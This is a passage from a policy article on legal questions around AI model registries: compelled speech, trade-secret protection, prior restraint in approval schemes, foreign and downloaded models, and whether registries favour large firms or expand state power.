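Earlier rulings by the same court suggest which registration questions would raise First Amendment problems. In September 2024 it sided with X, the social network, against a California law that made such companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought this forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A month earlier it had blocked a California requirement to report on how online services might harm children. California had pointed out that those reports would stay confidential, but the court found that the First Amendment still applied.

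A developer's address, parameter count and training compute are facts, while any answer to "How likely is your model to cause a catastrophe, and why is that acceptable?" is an opinion. Test results involve both, since a score is a fact but its meaning for public safety is a judgment. On a careful form, developers would report the test method and the score, and officials would decide what they mean.

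Courts may also ask whether the government uses what it collects. California once required charities to file the names of their major donors confidentially. The state rarely used the lists in investigations, and it accidentally put nearly 2,000 filings online. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it intruded too far on donors' freedom of association. AI developers can't easily make that argument, but the case is a warning to any office that collects information just in case it proves useful and then fails to protect it.

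### What protects trade secrets

A company keeps its legal rights in a trade secret only while the information stays secret, so publication worries xAI more than a confidential filing would. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, also exempts confidential business information. CCIA still wanted the 2024 rule to exempt the filings expressly, so that companies would not have to argue for the exemption each time. New York's law expressly exempts incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use.

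The Constitution adds some protection. In a 1984 case about health and safety data that the chemical company Monsanto had filed to register pesticides, the Supreme Court decided that the government might have taken the company's property, and might owe compensation, if it disclosed data it had expressly promised to keep secret. Monsanto had no such claim for data it filed after Congress had warned companies that disclosure was possible.

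A legislature that creates an AI registry should decide at the start which agencies may see each part of a filing. If it promises that only registry staff will read the filings and later wants to share them with energy regulators, developers could argue that it is breaking its promise. Legal protection also does little after a training method is stolen, because a court can punish the thief or award compensation, but a rival that has learned the method will still know it.

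### Why approval raises harder questions than filing

A duty to file may count as compelled speech. If releasing a model is speech, a duty to get approval first is a *prior restraint*, a rule that blocks speech before it happens, and American courts are especially suspicious of such rules.

Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the government treated it as a weapon that needed an export licence. A federal court ruled that the program was protected speech, but the case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

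They expect courts to accept a well-designed approval scheme even if the First Amendment applies. In 1965, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the law did not protect the film. An AI approval office would probably need similar deadlines and a quick appeal. Mark and Scher add that the law should specify what right a developer has to build a model, and when that right begins, so that courts know what procedure officials owe the developer.

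A registry that accepts every complete filing avoids most of this. Under the 2024 rule, a company that sent an incomplete answer had to correct it but could keep training its model. New York's ban on operating without a current statement goes further, and would work like a licence if the office kept rejecting statements as incomplete. The power to suspend a registration raises the same questions as the power to approve one, even though the first filing does not.

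### Developers abroad and downloaded models

The Commerce Department's rule covered Americans, companies organised in the United States and people located there, so a laboratory in Beijing that released a model online would not have had to file anything. The FRONTIER Act would apply more broadly, to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. That would include a foreign company with American customers, but enforcing the law abroad would be difficult.

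Buyer verification may be the only practical tool in such cases, because it applies to customers the government can reach. It works less well when nobody sells the model. A developer that publishes its weights for free may not care whether American hospitals use them. Lawmakers could follow the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes importers register substances made elsewhere. Under a similar rule, the first American company to offer a downloaded model as a paid service would have to register it. That company could report who uses the model and what its own tests found, but it would know little about the training data or the total compute.

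Identifying a downloaded model is difficult too. A seller could change the model's digital fingerprint by altering a single weight, then rename it. Hospitals would not have to check models below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3. Buyer verification would not affect a criminal who runs a model at home. McKernon and colleagues accept that prosecuting ordinary users would be a poor use of public money.

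### Does a registry favour large companies and the state?

Critics say registration protects the companies that already dominate AI. A large developer has lawyers who can fill in the form in any country, while a start-up may have to take an engineer off other work. Buyer verification could make this worse, because a cautious hospital might avoid free foreign models and pay a large American company instead.

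Lobbying over California's law is weak evidence for or against the view that the law favors large technology companies. Its opponents included CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Business Software Alliance, which all have such companies among their members. These groups would have had less reason to fight a law that helped those members. But trade groups oppose many kinds of rules, and Anthropic, a leading developer, supported the bill.

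The size of the duty matters more. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the industry group NetChoice warning that a proposed federal audit scheme could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. But according to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft Great American AI Act would require only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed auditor, so it would cover few start-ups. Size limits like this one, which the FRONTIER Act also uses, are a good answer to the objection that regulation favors incumbents, as long as legislators keep them up to date. They don't help a hospital that wants to use a free foreign model.

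Critics who worry about state power have a stronger case, because officials can lengthen a form much more easily than a legislature can pass a new law. An official who dislikes a company could use that power to overwhelm it with questions. The Commerce Department listed the subjects its questions had to cover but said they "may not be limited to" those subjects. New York's statement must contain whatever the office requires, and a privately held developer there already has to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years.

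Supporters can reply that developers already hold great power over the public with little outside scrutiny, and that legislators can limit what officials ask. Public consultation on the form would help. CCIA requested it for the 2024 questionnaire, but the department had planned instead to use an existing approval for surveys of the defence industry. A statute could list every question and require public comment before officials add another. It could also end the filing duty after five years unless legislators vote to keep it, which would force the office to show how it had used the answers.
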